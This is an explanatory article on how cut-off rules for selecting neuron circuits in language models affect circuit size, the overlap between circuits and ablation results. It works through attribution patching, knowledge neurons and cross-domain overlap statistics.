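# Choosing which neurons count as a circuit: cut-off thresholds and their effect on causal tests in language models

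## Background: neurons, circuits, scores and interventions

In research on language models, a circuit is a set of a model's internal parts that together produce one of its behaviours, such as adding two numbers or matching a verb to its subject. Finding circuits is part of mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain what a neural network computes by examining and altering its internal activity. In much recent work, researchers look for circuits among single neurons, of which even a small language model has hundreds of thousands. They score every neuron for its contribution to the behaviour, sort the neurons by score and keep those above a cut-off. The cut-off determines the circuit's size and affects later measurements, including the overlap between two circuits and the damage caused by disabling one.

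### Neurons in a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into a vector, and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Within a layer, attention moves information between positions in the text, and a feed-forward block, or multi-layer perceptron (MLP), then processes each position separately. Attention and the MLP both read from a running vector called the residual stream and add their output back to it. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into logits, one number for every token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more probable that token is as the next one.

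An MLP neuron is one hidden unit of the feed-forward block. The block multiplies the incoming vector by a matrix to get a longer vector, applies a non-linear function to each number in it, and then uses a second matrix, the down-projection, to return the result to the width of the stream. (Llama 3 and similar models use a gated version, in which each hidden unit is the product of two numbers computed from the incoming vector.) A neuron's activation is its number in the longer vector just before the down-projection, with a separate value at every token position. The down-projection holds one fixed vector per neuron, and the activation sets how much of that vector the block adds to the stream. Overwriting the activation therefore directly changes only what that neuron adds to the stream.

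Neurons are read at this point, before the down-projection, because the non-linear function acts on each hidden unit separately, which encourages individual units to carry distinct information (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*). The down-projection then mixes the units, so this reasoning does not apply to a single coordinate of its output.

The number of neurons in a model is the number of layers times the number of hidden units per layer. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) counted between 229,376 and 350,208 neurons in each of five models with roughly 2 to 4 billion parameters. Among larger models, Mistral-Small-24B has 1,310,720 neurons (40 layers of 32,768 units) and Mistral-Large-123B has 2,523,136 (88 layers of 28,672).

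### What a circuit consists of

Researchers represent the model as a graph whose nodes are the model's parts. An edge runs from one node to another if the first node's output feeds into the second's input. Every part adds its output to the same residual stream, so a node has edges to all nodes downstream of it, not only those in the next layer. A circuit is a small subgraph that accounts for the behaviour being studied.

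Some studies use individual neurons as the nodes of a circuit, while others use components, which are attention heads (the parallel units that make up attention) and whole MLP blocks. The models in Li and Subramani have between 234 and 1,188 components and roughly 300 to 1,000 times as many neurons. A component circuit that includes an MLP block includes all of that block's neurons, even those unrelated to the task, whereas a neuron circuit can include only some of them.

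Some researchers select edges instead. In *Have Faith in Faithfulness*, Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov (2024) searched for circuits among the 32,491 edges that connect the heads and MLP blocks of GPT-2 small. An edge circuit can keep a head's connection to one later block and drop its connection to another, which a set of nodes cannot represent. A size of "1 per cent" therefore means something different in each of the three settings, and percentages from an edge study do not apply to neurons. Most neuron-level work makes little use of edges. Li and Subramani, for example, treat a circuit as the set of nodes in it.

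### Patching one neuron on one pair of sentences

To find the neurons behind a behaviour, researchers write pairs of inputs that differ as little as possible but have different correct answers. Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, illustrate this with subject–verb agreement. The original input, "The keys on the table", calls for "are", while the alternative input, "The key on the table", calls for "is". Many papers call the original input clean and the alternative corrupted. Han and colleagues keep only pairs in which both inputs have the same number of tokens, so that every activation in one run has a counterpart at the same position in the other.

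A common way to measure the behaviour is the logit difference, here the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is". Suppose, with invented figures, that the original input gives "are" a logit of 6.0 and "is" a logit of 3.0. The logit difference is +3.0, so the model gives the correct verb a higher probability. On the alternative input the logits might be 3.5 and 5.5, a difference of −2.0. The subtraction cancels anything that raises both logits equally, such as a general expectation that a verb comes next. Li and Subramani instead use the log-probability of the correct answer, without subtracting a value for a rival answer.

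Activation patching tests whether a given neuron matters to this preference. It takes two prompts and three runs of the model (*PatchLens*, 2026). The researcher runs both prompts and stores the activations, then reruns one prompt with a single activation replaced by its value from the other run. Suppose a neuron has activation 2.0 on the plural sentence and 0.5 on the singular one. The researcher reruns the plural sentence with this neuron set to 0.5 and lets the rest of the model compute as usual. If the logit difference falls from 3.0 to 2.5, the neuron's effect on this pair is 0.5. The researcher can also patch in the opposite direction, setting the neuron to 2.0 in the singular run to see how far the preference moves towards "are". The technique is also called interchange intervention, causal tracing, resample ablation and causal mediation analysis (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How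 to use and interpret activation patching*).

The number of runs is a problem because each neuron must be patched separately on each pair. With the smallest neuron count in Li and Subramani's study and their 1,000 examples per task, one task takes about 229 million runs. If each token position is also patched separately, the number grows with the length of the prompt. Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024), in *AtP*, count 2.7 billion neuron nodes for a single 1,024-token prompt in DeepMind's Chinchilla 70B.

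### Scoring all neurons at once

Attribution patching replaces the patched runs with an estimate. The gradient of the logit difference with respect to a neuron's activation is a slope: it gives the change in the logit difference per unit of change in the activation, for small changes. Backpropagation, the procedure that also serves to train networks, delivers this slope for every neuron in one backward pass. Multiplying the slope by the change that a patch would make gives the score:

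**attribution score = (original activation − alternative activation) × gradient**

This is a first-order Taylor approximation, which treats the rest of the model as responding linearly to the neuron. Scoring all neurons on a pair takes two forward passes (one per input) and one backward pass, which reduces the 229 million runs to 2,000 forward and 1,000 backward passes.

Four invented neurons show how the two factors combine. The first, from the patching example, has a gradient of 0.4 on the original input.

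| Neuron | Activation, "keys" | Activation, "key" | Difference | Gradient | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.4 | 0.60 |
| B | 3.0 | 0.0 | 3.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| C | 1.2 | 1.1 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.09 |
| D | 0.2 | 1.0 | −0.8 | 0.5 | −0.40 |

Neuron B responds most strongly to grammatical number, but its score is zero because nothing that affects the verb depends on it at this point. Neuron C has the largest gradient, but its activation hardly differs between the two sentences, so swapping it would change little. Neuron A scores highest because its difference and gradient are both sizeable. Its score of 0.60 is close to the 0.5 measured in the patched run, and the gap arises because the true response curves where the formula assumes a straight line. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) documents cases where the estimate is much further off.

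Papers differ in the order of the subtraction. Kramár and colleagues subtract the original activation from the alternative one, so the score estimates the change in the metric, and a helpful neuron gets a negative score. Han and colleagues use the version above, in which a positive score means that the neuron's original activation supports the right answer.

Two variants of the formula recur in the neuron studies. Hanna and colleagues introduced one of them, EAP-IG, for edges. It replaces the gradient at the original input with the average gradient at several points (they chose five) on the straight line between the two inputs' token embeddings, the vectors the model starts from. A part can then still receive a substantial score when its effect has levelled off at the original input and the gradient there is close to zero.

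*RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) introduces relevance patching, which keeps the activation difference but replaces the gradient with a coefficient from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older technique that passes a network's output backward according to set rules. These rules treat the attention pattern, the normalisation scale and the non-linear factor of the activation function as constants during the backward pass. Relevance patching still takes two forward passes and one backward pass.

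### Signs, examples and positions

Neuron D has a negative score. More activity from it would favour "are", but it is less active on "keys" than on "key", so its state on the original input works against the right answer. Whether it belongs in the circuit depends on what the circuit is for. Han and colleagues keep only neurons with positive scores. Hanna and colleagues rank edges by absolute score. They note that a circuit of the edges with the highest signed scores would perform better on the task, but would leave out parts that matter because they work against the right answer. Of the four neurons above, A and C have the highest signed scores, while A and D have the highest absolute scores.

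A task consists of many pairs, so researchers have to combine the scores. Han and colleagues add up the signed scores over all examples. Under the straight-line assumption, reversing a pair doesn't change a neuron's score. If "The key on the table" becomes the original, the activation difference of neuron A changes sign, but so does the gradient, because the metric is now "is" minus "are", and the product is again +0.60. However, scores can cancel when a neuron helps on some sentences and hinders on others. If it scores +0.60 on half of the pairs and −0.60 on the other half, its sum is zero, and it drops out of the ranking although it affects every sentence. Kramár and colleagues take the absolute value on each pair before they average, which avoids the cancellation but loses the sign. Li and Subramani instead build a circuit for each example and combine the circuits afterwards.

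The same issue arises across token positions within a sentence. Han and colleagues score neurons only at the last token of the prompt ("table" in the example), immediately before the answer. These scores omit what a neuron does earlier, at the word "keys", even if attention later carries the result to the end of the sentence. Li and Subramani sum each neuron's score over all positions. Arora and colleagues treat the same neuron at two positions as two nodes, so the number of nodes in their circuits can exceed the number of distinct neurons.

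### Ablating a set of neurons

The scores only estimate each neuron's effect, so researchers test the top-ranked neurons causally by intervening on the whole selected set in an actual run of the model and measuring the result, usually as a loss of accuracy. The joint effect may not equal the sum of the individual scores, because the model is nonlinear and neurons can duplicate or counteract one another.

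Ablating a neuron means replacing its activation with a value that no longer carries the information of interest. Zero ablation sets the activation to 0. Mean ablation sets it to the neuron's average over a reference set of inputs. Li and Subramani, for example, average over the task's alternative inputs, separately at each position. Counterfactual ablation applies activation patching to a whole set of neurons, setting each to its value on the paired alternative input. For neuron A in the plural sentence, the three replacement values would be 0, perhaps 1.2, and 0.5.

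The choice of replacement value affects how much an ablation reduces accuracy. Zero may lie outside a neuron's normal range, and then the model can fail for reasons unrelated to the neuron's function. An average is a milder substitute, though it too may be a value that no real input produces. Counterfactual values come from a real input, but they push the model towards the wrong verb as well as removing information. Han and colleagues compared the three methods on Qwen2.5-32B, each time ablating the highest-scoring 0.1 per cent of neurons for one language task and testing the model on another. Accuracy fell by an average of 19.6 percentage points under counterfactual ablation, 8.5 under zero ablation and 6.2 under mean ablation. The same neurons can look three times as important under one method as under another, so a drop in accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing the method. Relative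 comparisons between circuits depend less on the method. When Li and Subramani repeated their zero ablations as mean ablations, the two sets of accuracy drops for neuron circuits at their main settings correlated at 0.86 (with EAP-IG scores) and 0.80 (with RelP).

### Faithfulness, necessity and specificity

Faithfulness, or sufficiency, is how much of the full model's behaviour remains when researchers ablate everything outside the circuit. To make tasks comparable, Hanna and colleagues rescale the metric so that the full model's value is 0 on the alternative inputs and 1 on the original inputs. In the running example, the values before rescaling are −2.0 and +3.0. A circuit with a logit difference of 2.0 is 4 points above the lower value, out of a range of 5, so its faithfulness is 0.8. Arora and colleagues instead set 0 at the metric's value when they ablate every node under study.

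To test necessity, the researcher makes the opposite intervention, ablating the circuit and leaving the rest of the model alone. Almost any large enough intervention hurts a model somewhat, so Li and Subramani compare the circuit with a control set of the same size, drawn at random from the neurons outside it. Necessity is the accuracy after ablating the control minus the accuracy after ablating the circuit, divided by the accuracy of the untouched model. If a model scores 90 per cent normally, 85 after the control ablation and 40 after the circuit ablation, the circuit's necessity is (85 − 40)/90, or 0.5.

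A circuit can be faithful without being necessary. If two groups of neurons could each produce "are" without the other, either group alone would pass a test of faithfulness, but neither would be necessary. Arora and colleagues therefore also report completeness, which measures how much of the behaviour remains when they ablate the circuit. The ideal value is 0.

A circuit may be necessary for a task without being specific to it. Neurons that help the model read any sentence will be necessary for both subject–verb agreement and arithmetic written in words. Specificity is how much more performance on a task drops after ablating its own circuit than after ablating another task's circuit. Li and Subramani measure this as a gap in percentage points. If performance on agreement drops 50 points when they ablate its own circuit and 12 on average when they ablate other tasks' circuits, the gap is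 38. Han and colleagues work with groups of tasks and never test a task on its own neurons, because they regard an effect there as trivial. They divide the average drop on other tasks from the same domain (such as language) by the average drop on tasks from different domains. A ratio of 10 is not comparable to a gap of 10 points, and the ratio can become very large simply because the drop in the denominator is close to zero.

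### From a score to a circuit

All these tests require a definite set of neurons, but attribution patching only gives each neuron a score. In the small table, a minimum score of 0.5 gives a circuit with neuron A alone, and a minimum of 0.05 adds neuron C. Nothing in the formula favours either value. Kramár and colleagues use attribution patching as a first filter, then check the top-ranked neurons with real patches. This removes neurons with inflated estimates, but the checked effects are also on a continuous scale, so even these better scores need a cut-off.

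Causal tests don't determine the cut-off either. The complete model is a perfectly faithful circuit but explains nothing, and Hanna and colleagues expect larger circuits in general to be more faithful but harder to interpret. A neuron is either in a circuit or not, so someone has to choose how far down the ranking the circuit extends, whether by a minimum score, a number of neurons or a percentage.

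## Rules for cutting the ranking, and what arithmetic says about size and overlap

Even on a short ranking, common cut-off rules give circuits of different sizes. Suppose ten neurons have scores of 4.0, 2.0, 1.0, 0.8, 0.6, 0.5, 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2, which add up to 10.0. Keeping the top three gives 3 neurons. Keeping every neuron that scores at least 0.8, a fifth of the highest score, gives 4. Adding neurons from the top until their scores reach 80 per cent of the total gives 5, because the first four scores add up to 7.8 and the first five to 8.4. Keeping every neuron that scores at least 0.5 gives 6.

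The rules also react differently when the scores change. The table shows the results for the original list, two altered versions of it, and a flat list (1.3, 1.2, 1.1, 1.1, 1.0, 1.0, 0.9, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7) that also adds up to 10.0.

| Rule | Original list | All scores doubled | Top score raised to 8.0 | Flat list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top three | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| At least a fifth of the highest score | 4 | 4 | 2 | 10 |
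| 80 per cent of the total | 5 | 5 | 4 | 8 |
| Score of at least 0.5 | 6 | 8 | 6 | 10 |

Doubling every score doesn't change the neurons' relative importance, and it changes the circuit only under the absolute-minimum rule. Raising only the top score halves the circuit under the fraction-of-maximum rule, although the scores of the two neurons that drop out haven't changed. Taking the top three neurons gives a circuit of the same size on both the original list and the flat list, but those neurons hold 70 per cent of the total score on the original list and 36 per cent on the flat one.

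### Rules that fix the size

Researchers mostly use eight kinds of rule to cut the ranking. Each keeps one quantity the same across tasks and models, while other quantities vary.

| Rule | Kept the same | Free to differ |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed number of neurons | Circuit size | Share of the model; lowest score admitted |
| Percentage of all neurons | Share of the model | Size between models; lowest score admitted |
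| Quota per layer | Number or share taken from each layer | Lowest score admitted in each layer |
| Absolute score | Lowest score admitted | Size |
| Fraction of the highest score | Lowest score relative to the top neuron | Size; lowest score in absolute terms |
| Share of total attribution | Part of the total that the circuit, or each neuron, must cover | Size |
| Consensus threshold | How often a neuron must recur across examples | Size, which can be zero |
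| Faithfulness target | Behaviour that the circuit retains | Size |

Keeping a fixed number of neurons is convenient for comparing scoring methods, because their scores may be on different scales. *Neuron-Level Knowledge Attribution in Large Language Models* (2023) compares eight methods by the ten MLP neurons that each ranks highest for a known fact. With the paper's own method, zeroing the ten neurons lowered the probability of the correct word from 7.1 to 3.4 per cent in GPT-2 and from 21.5 to 9.2 per cent in Llama-7B. Comparing models is harder, because ten neurons are a larger share of a small model than of a large one. They make up 0.027 per cent of the 36,864 neurons in BERT-base (12 layers of 3,072), but 0.0004 per cent of those in Mistral-Large-123B.

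A percentage removes that difference. Han and colleagues take the top 0.1 per cent of neurons for each task, which gives 1,311 neurons in their smallest model and 2,523 in their largest. They choose only neurons with positive scores, but this doesn't shrink the circuit, because the percentage is of all the neurons in the model. Li and Subramani apply percentages to single examples and try 1, 5, 10, 20 and 30 per cent. Their models are far smaller, but at 10 per cent a circuit in the smallest of them has about 22,900 neurons, nine times as many as Han and colleagues' largest circuit.

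Under a percentage rule, every task in a given model gets a circuit of the same size. That makes overlaps easier to compare, but it doesn't account for how many neurons each task depends on. If one task depends on 50 neurons and another on 5,000, a cut at 1,311 fills the first circuit with neurons that hardly matter and leaves out most of the neurons the second task depends on.

With a quota per layer, researchers rank each layer separately and take the same number or percentage of neurons from each. *Darkness Visible* (2026) uses the simplest case, taking the top 20 of the 3,072 neurons in a single layer. In Mistral-Small-24B, a quota of 0.1 per cent would take 33 neurons from each of the 40 layers, about the same total as a global 0.1 per cent. It would include neurons from layers whose scores are generally low, but it would also fix in advance how many come from each layer. Han and colleagues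 rank all layers together and find that most of the selected neurons are in the middle and later layers, which a quota could not have shown.

### Rules that fix a score

Arora and colleagues set an absolute minimum score in their main experiments, but they vary it and plot the result against circuit size, so their findings don't depend much on any single value. Using one minimum for several tasks is riskier because the scores may not be in comparable units. Logit differences, log-probabilities and probabilities are not comparable, and even with one metric, the units can depend on how researchers combine examples. Han and colleagues sum scores over all pairs, and their tasks have between 204 and 2,664 pairs before they discard those that the model gets wrong. A neuron with the same effect on every pair could therefore score about 13 times as high on one task as on another. Their percentage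 rule avoids this problem, but a fixed minimum would give the task with more pairs a larger circuit. Averaging over pairs would also avoid it.

Dividing by the highest score also removes the units. Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021), in *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, kept neurons that scored more than 0.2 times the maximum. *Knowing Bias, Doing Better* (2026) still uses this rule to find neurons linked to a model's knowledge of social bias, which it then strengthens to make the model's answers less biased. In that paper, performance gradually got worse as the required fraction rose, apparently because the stricter cut excluded useful neurons. The rule's drawback is that one neuron's score determines the cut-off for all the others, as the column with the raised top score shows. The fourth score in the original list is exactly a fifth of the first, so the rule keeps 4 neurons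 if it is worded "at least a fifth" but 3 if it is worded "more than a fifth".

A cut-off based on the share of total attribution can be cumulative, as in the 80 per cent example, or it can set a minimum share for each neuron. Arora and colleagues use a minimum share in a case study in which Llama 3.1 8B Instruct names the capital of the state containing Dallas. They keep a neuron if its RelP score is at least 0.5 per cent of the sum of the model's five highest logits, and 257 neurons pass. At most 200 could pass if the scores were all positive and added up to that sum. More than 200 can pass because RelP conserves attribution from one layer to the next, so a contribution that runs through neurons in several layers can be counted several times, and because negative scores can offset positive ones.

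The total therefore needs a clear definition. If two neurons with scores of −1.0 are added to the original ten, the signed scores sum to 8.0, and the top three neurons, which total 7.0, pass 80 per cent. If the total is instead the sum of absolute scores, it is 12.0, and a ranking by absolute score needs six neurons to reach 80 per cent, including both negative ones.

### Rules that need more than one ranking

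A consensus threshold combines circuits from many examples. Li and Subramani first extract a circuit for each of 1,000 examples of a task, then keep the neurons that appear in at least a share P of them:

**task circuit = all neurons for which (number of single-example circuits containing the neuron) ÷ (number of examples) ≥ P**

At P = 50 per cent, a neuron must appear in at least 500 of the 1,000 single-example circuits to enter the task circuit. If each single-example circuit has n neurons, the 1,000 circuits have 1,000n places in total. Each admitted neuron fills at least 500 of them, so the task circuit can have at most 2n neurons. In general, the limit is n/P. The task circuit can also be empty, since the single-example circuits may have no neuron in common. Its size therefore depends on both the rule for single examples and how much their circuits overlap.

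Under a faithfulness target, the circuit is the smallest set of neurons that preserves, say, 80 per cent of the behaviour. Finding that set by exhaustive search would mean testing every subset, and even ten neurons have 1,023 non-empty subsets. In practice, researchers add neurons in ranked order until the set meets the target. Arora and colleagues do not set a target in advance, but they interpret their results similarly when they report that about 200 neurons are enough for nearly perfect faithfulness on subject–verb agreement.

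A circuit with 80 per cent of total attribution can have a faithfulness other than 0.8, because a model's output is not in general linear in its neurons' activations and the scores do not in general add up to the full effect. Measuring faithfulness at each candidate size therefore requires separate runs with the remaining neurons ablated, and the result can change with the ablation method. Faithfulness may also fall after it first reaches the target, if the next neurons in the ranking make the right answer less likely.

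### The knowledge neurons of 2021

Dai and colleagues combined two of these rules in an early and influential search for small sets of neurons in BERT-base that express a given fact. BERT fills in blanks, so they gave it sentences such as "The capital of Ireland is ____". They covered 27,738 facts across 34 relations, such as "capital" or "place of birth", with an average of 8.63 phrasings per relation.

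They scored each neuron at the position of the blank with integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along a path, as EAP-IG does. The path ran from an activation of 0 to the neuron's activation on the prompt, in 20 steps. If the integral is computed exactly, the score equals the probability of the correct answer with the neuron intact minus the probability with that neuron set to zero, so it can't exceed the probability with the neuron intact. If BERT gives the right answer a probability of 0.05, an absolute minimum score of 0.1 would select no neurons for that fact, which is a good reason to use a relative cut.

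"Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers" first kept, for each phrasing of a fact, the neurons that scored more than 0.2 times the highest score. Because these sets may include neurons that respond to a phrasing's syntax or vocabulary, the paper then kept only neurons that appeared in the sets of more than a given percentage of the phrasings, on the assumption that different phrasings share the neurons for the fact but not those for the wording. For each relation, it started the percentage at 70 and adjusted it in steps of 5 points until facts had between two and five neurons on average.

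If a relation has nine phrasings, a neuron that must appear in more than 70 per cent of them must appear in at least seven. Lowering the threshold to 65 per cent reduces this to six, and lowering it to 60 per cent leaves it at six. If a relation has only four phrasings, the neuron must appear in at least three to exceed 70 per cent and in all four to exceed 75 per cent.

The procedure found an average of 4.13 neurons per fact, but it adjusts the filter until the average is between two and five, so this figure doesn't show that BERT stores a fact in about four neurons. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) reports that before the adjustment, with the filter at 70 per cent, the average was about 0.2 neurons for one relation and 10.5 for another. Bringing relations into the range of two to five required filters from about 52 to 81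 per cent. Relations that end up with similar numbers of neurons therefore differ greatly in how consistently their phrasings point to the same neurons.

Setting the selected neurons to zero lowered the probability of the correct answer by 29.03 per cent on average, and doubling their activations raised it by 31.17 per cent. Dai and colleagues also ranked neurons by activation alone, adjusting the thresholds to get sets of similar size (an average of 3.96 neurons). Zeroing those lowered the probability by only 1.47 per cent, so ranking by attribution score selected neurons with far more influence than ranking by activation did. However, about 70 per cent of the original probability remained on average after the attribution-selected neurons were zeroed, so the answer does not depend on these neurons alone. Dai and colleagues noted that a relation spread over more neurons would need a larger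 set for better control.

They also used a different cut-off to erase a whole relation. They took the 20 neurons that appeared most often among its facts and set their output vectors to zero. Erasing "place of birth" raised the model's perplexity (a measure of how poorly it predicts the text) by 106.6 per cent on that relation and 1.1 per cent on others. For "country of citizenship", the rises were 36.7 and 4.2 per cent.

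Niu and colleagues objected to the idea that such neurons store knowledge. They applied the same procedure to agreement between determiners and nouns and found one neuron for the singular and another for the plural. The procedure identified the plural neuron for every noun they paired with "these" or "those". Setting this neuron to zero made plural determiners less probable, but it had the same effect on "scattered", which tends to occur with plural nouns but does not require them. Editing the neurons reversed at most 5.2 per cent of the model's choices between a grammatical and an ungrammatical determiner, such as "those" and "that" before "horses". Niu and colleagues conclude that the neurons contain patterns of word use and that the rest of the model determines the final choice. Their results weaken the claim that these neurons store knowledge more than the claim that they have some influence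 on the output.

They also criticised the way Dai and colleagues' method measures how localised a fact is. Both available measures, the number of neurons at the starting filter and the filter needed to reach two to five neurons, depend on adjustable thresholds. Niu and colleagues propose a measure without any. They scale each prompt's vector of scores to length one and put the vectors into a matrix:

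**similarity = (σ² − 1) ÷ (n − 1)**

Here n is the number of prompts and σ is the largest singular value of the matrix. σ grows as the score vectors point more nearly in the same direction. The result is 1 when all prompts have proportional scores and 0 when their score vectors are at right angles to each other. This measure needs no cut-off because it compares whole score vectors, but it does not identify which neurons to ablate.

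Later work questions the second filter's assumption that different phrasings of a fact share neurons. *Knowledge Localization* (2024) presents facts that researchers cannot assign to a fixed set of knowledge neurons, and proposes linking neurons to the particular query instead of the fact. *Darkness Visible* reports that very different facts share neurons. Across 20 prompts with answers such as "Paris", "Jupiter" and "Au", eight neurons each appeared in the top 20 for at least 16 prompts. Zeroing each prompt's top 20 raised the probability of the correct answer by 8.0 percentage points on average, whereas zeroing neurons that store the answer should lower it. The test covers few prompts and only one layer, and it selects a fixed 20 neurons per prompt instead of applying Dai and colleagues' two filters. *Knowing Bias, Doing Better* still requires neurons to recur across questions, but finds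 that requiring them to recur too often discards neurons that help on only some questions.

### How much two random circuits overlap

The claim that two tasks share neurons needs a comparison with chance, and chance overlap depends on the cut-off. The Jaccard overlap of two circuits is the number of neurons they share divided by the number in either. Suppose a researcher draws two sets at random and independently, each with a fraction p of the model's neurons. A given neuron is in both sets with probability p × p. It is in at least one with probability p + p − p², since adding the two fractions counts the shared neurons twice. For large sets, the expected Jaccard overlap is close to the ratio of these two probabilities:

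**chance overlap ≈ p² ÷ (2p − p²) = p ÷ (2 − p)**

In Mistral-Small-24B, two random circuits of 1,311 neurons share 1.3 neurons on average. Together they contain about 2,621 different ones, so their overlap is about 0.05 per cent. At p = 5 per cent, the chance overlap is 2.6 per cent, about 50 times as high. When p is small, the formula is roughly p/2, so doubling the size of both circuits doubles the overlap expected from chance. Han and colleagues mention this as one reason why differences between groups of tasks shrink at looser cut-offs.

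The formula assumes that every neuron can enter either circuit. If both circuits come from the same smaller pool, containing a fraction q of the model's neurons, each takes up a larger part of that pool. Replacing p with p/q gives

**chance overlap in a shared pool ≈ p ÷ (2q − p)**

| Circuit size, as a share of all neurons | Any neuron eligible | Same half of the neurons eligible | Same quarter eligible |
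|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 0.025% | 0.05% | 0.10% |
| 0.1% | 0.05% | 0.10% | 0.20% |
| 1% | 0.50% | 1.0% | 2.0% |
| 5% | 2.6% | 5.3% | 11.1% |
| 10% | 5.3% | 11.1% | 25.0% |

Restricting circuits to positively scored neurons can have this effect. If half of a model's neurons have positive scores, and they are the same half for both tasks, the second column of overlaps applies. But a neuron can score positively on one task and negatively on the other. If the two positive halves are independent, the expected overlap stays at p/(2 − p), because each circuit is drawn from a smaller pool but fewer neurons are eligible for both, and these two changes cancel out. The expected overlap for two actual tasks could lie anywhere between these cases, or below p/(2 − p) if the positive halves share fewer neurons than independence would predict. To find it, a researcher can count the neurons that score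 positively on both tasks, or repeatedly draw random circuits from each task's positive neurons.

When high scores are concentrated in a few layers, the selected neurons come from a smaller pool, which also raises the overlap expected by chance. Dai and colleagues found most of their knowledge neurons in BERT's topmost layers. Facts from different relations shared 0.09 neurons on average, which they describe as almost none. Random sets averaging 4.13 neurons, drawn from all of BERT, would share about 0.0005, so the observed figure is nearly 200 times the chance value. If all the neurons came from the same two layers, the chance value would be about 0.003, and the observed figure would still be some 30 times as high.

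Two tasks' circuits can overlap far more than chance predicts without the tasks sharing a computation. Some neurons are highly active on almost any text, and any method that selects them will produce overlapping circuits. In Dai and colleagues' baseline, which ranked neurons by activation, facts from different relations shared 1.92 of about four neurons, yet zeroing these neurons had almost no effect on the answers. Exceeding the overlap between random sets is therefore only a minimum standard. Comparing related tasks with unrelated ones is more informative, provided that all the circuits are the same size and come from the same scoring method.

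### What a Jaccard value means for two circuits

Jaccard values are easy to misread as the share of neurons that two circuits have in common. If both circuits have n neurons and share s of them, the Jaccard overlap is J = s/(2n − s). Solving for s/n gives the share of either circuit that is also in the other:

**share in common = 2J ÷ (1 + J)**

A Jaccard overlap of one third thus means that half of each circuit is in the other. At the 0.1 per cent cut-off, Han and colleagues report a mean Jaccard overlap of 12.9 per cent for tasks in the same domain and 3.0 per cent for tasks in different domains. If two circuits had an overlap of exactly 12.9 per cent, 22.9 per cent of each would be in the other; at exactly 3.0 per cent, the share would be 5.8 per cent. The conversion lowers the ratio between the two figures from 4.3 to 3.9.

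This conversion does not work for circuits of different sizes. Their Jaccard overlap can be at most the smaller size divided by the larger, because they can share no more neurons than the smaller circuit contains, and together they contain at least as many as the larger one. Circuits of 1,000 and 10,000 neurons therefore cannot overlap by more than 10 per cent, even if the larger one contains all of the smaller one. In the list of ten scores, the top three neurons and the six that score at least 0.5 overlap by 50 per cent, although both sets come from the same ranking for the same task.

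Unequal sizes also change the overlap expected by chance. For random circuits that contain fractions p₁ and p₂ of the neurons, it is about p₁p₂/(p₁ + p₂ − p₁p₂), or 0.09 per cent for circuits of 0.1 and 1 per cent. This is a particular problem with cut-offs on the score, consensus thresholds and faithfulness targets, which all let circuit size vary between tasks. A low overlap may then come from a difference in size rather than from different neurons at the top of the rankings. Dividing the number of shared neurons by the size of each circuit shows which. If circuits of 1,000 and 4,000 neurons share 800, their Jaccard overlap is only 19 per cent, but the shared neurons make up 80 per cent of the smaller circuit and 20 per cent of the larger.

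## Ablating one task's neurons and testing another, at four cut-offs

Han and colleagues use circuits of equal size for every task in a model to ask whether language models are organized like the human brain. In people, largely separate brain networks support language, formal reasoning, reasoning about other minds and reasoning about physical objects. If a model has a similar division, two tasks should share many neurons when they come from the same domain and few when they don't. Disabling one task's circuit should also harm other tasks in its domain but have little effect on tasks in other domains.

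### Forty-six tasks and six models

The 46 tasks comprise 8 in language, 20 in formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic and short computer programs), 9 in physical reasoning and 9 in social reasoning. Each task consists of pairs of prompts with different correct answers. One arithmetic pair is "666 / 18 =" and "486 / 18 =", and one social pair is about how Ali feels after winning or losing a competition. The six models have 24 to 123 billion parameters and come from the Mistral, Qwen, OLMo and Llama families. For each model, Han and colleagues kept only the pairs in which it answered both prompts correctly, and dropped a task if fewer than 60 per cent of its pairs passed (guessing would give 25 per cent). That left between 35 tasks (OLMo-2-32B) and all 46 (Qwen2.5-72B).

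Their main cut-off selects the top 0.1 per cent of all the model's neurons and excludes any without a positive score. They repeated the comparison at 0.05, 1 and 5 per cent.

### Overlap within and across domains

Han and colleagues averaged the Jaccard overlap for each pair of tasks over the models that had both. The table gives these means and the overlap expected between two random circuits of the same size.

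| Cut-off | Same domain | Different domains | Ratio | Difference (points) | Random circuits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 5.4 | 10.4 | 0.025% |
| 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 4.3 | 9.9 | 0.05% |
| 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 2.1 | 5.1 | 0.50% |
| 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 1.4 | 3.9 | 2.6% |

Tasks from the same domain share more neurons than tasks from different domains at every cut-off, but the gap shrinks steadily as the circuits grow, both as a ratio and as a difference. Han and colleagues tested the gap by shuffling the domain labels 10,000 times and counting how often a shuffled gap was as large as the real one. They report p < 0.0001 at all four cut-offs. That is the lowest value 10,000 shuffles can give, so the test confirms a gap at each cut-off but can't show that it becomes much smaller.

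Even tasks from different domains share far more neurons than they would by chance. In Qwen2.5-32B, a 0.1 per cent circuit has 1,769 neurons. Two such circuits with an overlap of 3.0 per cent share about 103 neurons, while two random circuits of the same size would share about 2. At the 0.1 per cent cut-off, the cross-domain overlap is 60 times the chance value and the within-domain overlap is nearly 260 times. At 5 per cent, these multiples fall to 4 and 5.5.

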